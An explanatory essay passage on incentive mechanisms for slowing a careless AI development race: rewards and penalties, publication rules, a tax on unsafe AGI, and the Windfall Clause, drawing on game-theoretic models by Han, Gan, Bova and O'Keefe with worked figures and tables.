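*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for careful developers with penalties for careless ones. It uses the race model from *To regulate or not*, again assuming that careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Under that assumption, when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

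The reward in their model is extra speed, not cash. A careful developer can speed up a rival that acted safely in the previous round, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, but doing so slows the careful developer down. It can also penalise a rival that acted unsafely, for example by reporting it to the authorities, which slows both of them down.

Rewards reduce carelessness only if the rival gains more speed than the helper loses. If the final prize is very large, developers that give rewards tend to replace careless ones when the chance of a setback is above

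1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3 × 1.5).

If the rival gains as much speed as the helper gives up, this threshold is 78%, the same as without rewards. If the helper gives up 1.5 units of speed and its rival gains 3, the threshold falls to 44%. Two developers that reward each other then move 2.5 times as fast as ordinary careful developers, and faster than two careless ones.

Developers that give rewards remain rare, because careful rivals that accept rewards without giving any do better. Reward-givers can still replace careless developers, but ordinary careful developers then replace the reward-givers.

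Penalties can work even when they slow the careful developer as much as the careless one. If they are strong enough to stop both, careful developers have the advantage throughout the range from 33% to 78%. Penalties usually reduce carelessness more than rewards do, except when rewards are costly but very effective.

Penalties have a drawback when the chance of a setback is below 33%, because developers as a group then do better by skipping precautions, and strong penalties can stop them. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties may work better when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

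Their calculation includes only the developers' gains and losses, so it could treat a penalty as excessive even if it protected the public. Their case for rewards also depends on what makes AI dangerous. Helping careful developers move faster is a good idea if the danger comes from skipped precautions, but it could do harm if the danger comes from too little time for safety research, as in Gan's model. A sponsor unsure which is true could pay for careful developers' safety tests instead of giving them more computing power for capability research.

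### Publishing the results

In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its research immediately, none can get ahead. Each laboratory also takes into account all the danger its research adds, because that research now advances the shared frontier, and every laboratory's survival and arrival date depend on that frontier.

This second effect makes publication as powerful as a common rule, and so stronger than simply removing the contest.

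Any delay in publishing a discovery restores some of the incentive to race. If a laboratory kept a discovery secret for six months and gained a six-month lead over two equally advanced rivals, its chance of winning the commercial prize would rise from 33% to 44% under Gan's formula. A laboratory could also publish its minor results and keep its best work private.

A prize that makes only the winner publish is much weaker than what Gan models, because losers and companies that never enter can keep their methods secret. The ARC Prize's publication requirement spread useful methods among entrants, but the leading companies' most capable systems stayed outside the contest. A sponsor could ask all entrants to publish at several points during the contest, though this might drive away those with the most valuable methods.

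Publication also gives the findings to people who would misuse them. Gan mentions foreign rivals but leaves them out of his calculations, and his model does not include criminals or terrorists. For a method that finds software flaws, a sponsor might first share the details with the software's maintainers and publish them after the repairs. That would protect the public better, but it would also let the developer keep some of its lead. Publishing only safety findings would avoid much of the risk of misuse, but laboratories could still compete by keeping their capability research secret.

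### A tax on unsafe AGI

A government could discourage racing by taxing the developer that builds AGI, with a rate of zero for the safest possible system and up to 100% for the most dangerous. In the all-pay contest described earlier, a team invested 0.2 and had a 20% chance of building AGI. If it expected a 50% tax, it would invest 0.05 and have a 10% chance. At a rate of two-thirds or more, it wouldn't invest at all.

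These figures show only how a tax reduces investment, because the team in that contest doesn't choose how safe its system will be. A real developer would also have a reason to make its system safer and pay a lower rate, but only if it trusted the government to measure safety correctly.

The government would have to make that measurement before anything went wrong, since a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect the tax. If officials could identify the most dangerous systems, banning them would be simpler than taxing them. A tax might be more useful for systems whose danger is moderate or uncertain.

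Companies could also move their profits to countries with lower taxes. A single country could tax only the developers in its jurisdiction, so the tax would eventually need international agreement. That would be difficult, but a few countries do most of the advanced research, so an agreement among their governments could cover most of it.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to give up part of the reward themselves. According to EA Forum's *windfall clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested that AI firms commit to donating much of any extremely large profits. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned this idea into a draft policy. A firm would sign a binding contract, and its donations would depend on its annual profit as a share of world output:

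| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would donate $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so the 20% rate would start at a profit of more than $1 trillion, many times Anthropic's present revenue.

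O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI and support people who lose their jobs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the clause would also make development safer. It adds the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, using the version in which all firms know each other's capability.

The clause makes winning less valuable relative to losing, because the donated money goes to the same causes whichever firm wins. How much this helps depends on what the firms think of those causes. Bova and colleagues measure a firm's attitude to the donation with "donation enmity", which is 0 if the firm values a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

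Their main example has two firms, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5. With a donation enmity of 0.25, their formulas give these results:

| Share of the winner's profit pledged | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.65 |
| All | 0% | 0.75 |

A payoff of 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping all the money. Bova and colleagues find that, in their example, both firms do better by pledging everything as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. The firms value avoiding a disaster more than the profit they give up. They will accept causes they like less when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors.

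The draft clause would reduce the danger much less than a full pledge. The firm in the 2060 example donates about 10% of its profit, which lowers the chance of disaster only from 23% to 21%. Even a firm whose profits equaled 10% of world output would donate only about 18% of them. Bova and colleagues' strongest results therefore apply to a far more demanding pledge than the one O'Keefe and colleagues drafted.

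A pledge could be smaller if firms waited until they knew who was ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6. With a donation enmity of 0.25, a pledge of 47% would be enough to make it choose total safety, and the leader would prefer this to having no clause. But if the leader were so far ahead that it would choose total safety anyway, it would only lose money by signing. Waiting also lets a firm become confident that it will win, which makes the promise more expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to sign while a windfall is still unlikely and the expected cost is low.

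These results depend on the assumption that firms are racing for something they can share. A company that fears how a rival would use AGI, or wants to control AGI itself, will want to win almost as much even if the winner donates money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits but not control.

### Who would sign, and who would enforce it?

If only some firms sign the clause, investors may prefer the others, because those firms can keep more of their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest donating shares instead of cash and letting the firm sell new shares that are paid first. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm risks a disadvantage by signing before the others. Under either proposal, a new competitor could refuse to sign, and a single refusal would keep Bova and colleagues' version from taking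 effect.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways a firm could try to escape the clause. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole group of companies. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but American company law generally requires firms to account for their debts before paying dividends. The harder problem is that a firm earning 1% of world output might be powerful enough to defeat lawsuits or threaten officials. They suggest giving the organisation that distributes the donations a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit these measures might fail, and they aren't confident that firms should adopt the clause.

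In 2020 the clause was still a proposal, and O'Keefe and colleagues were unsure whether leading AI firms would sign it. They cited OpenAI's profit cap as a precedent, and OpenAI had helped fund their report. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, before its profits were large enough for the cap to apply. Anthropic has set aside shares for public benefit, which is a smaller commitment but doesn't depend on an enormous profit.

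OpenAI's experience suggests a voluntary limit is most likely to fail when a company needs new investors, which can happen long before any windfall. A contract with an outside organisation would be harder to cancel than a cap that a company can renegotiate with its own shareholders. But to enforce it, that organisation would need enough money and independence to sue one of the richest companies in the world, perhaps decades after the people who signed it had left.
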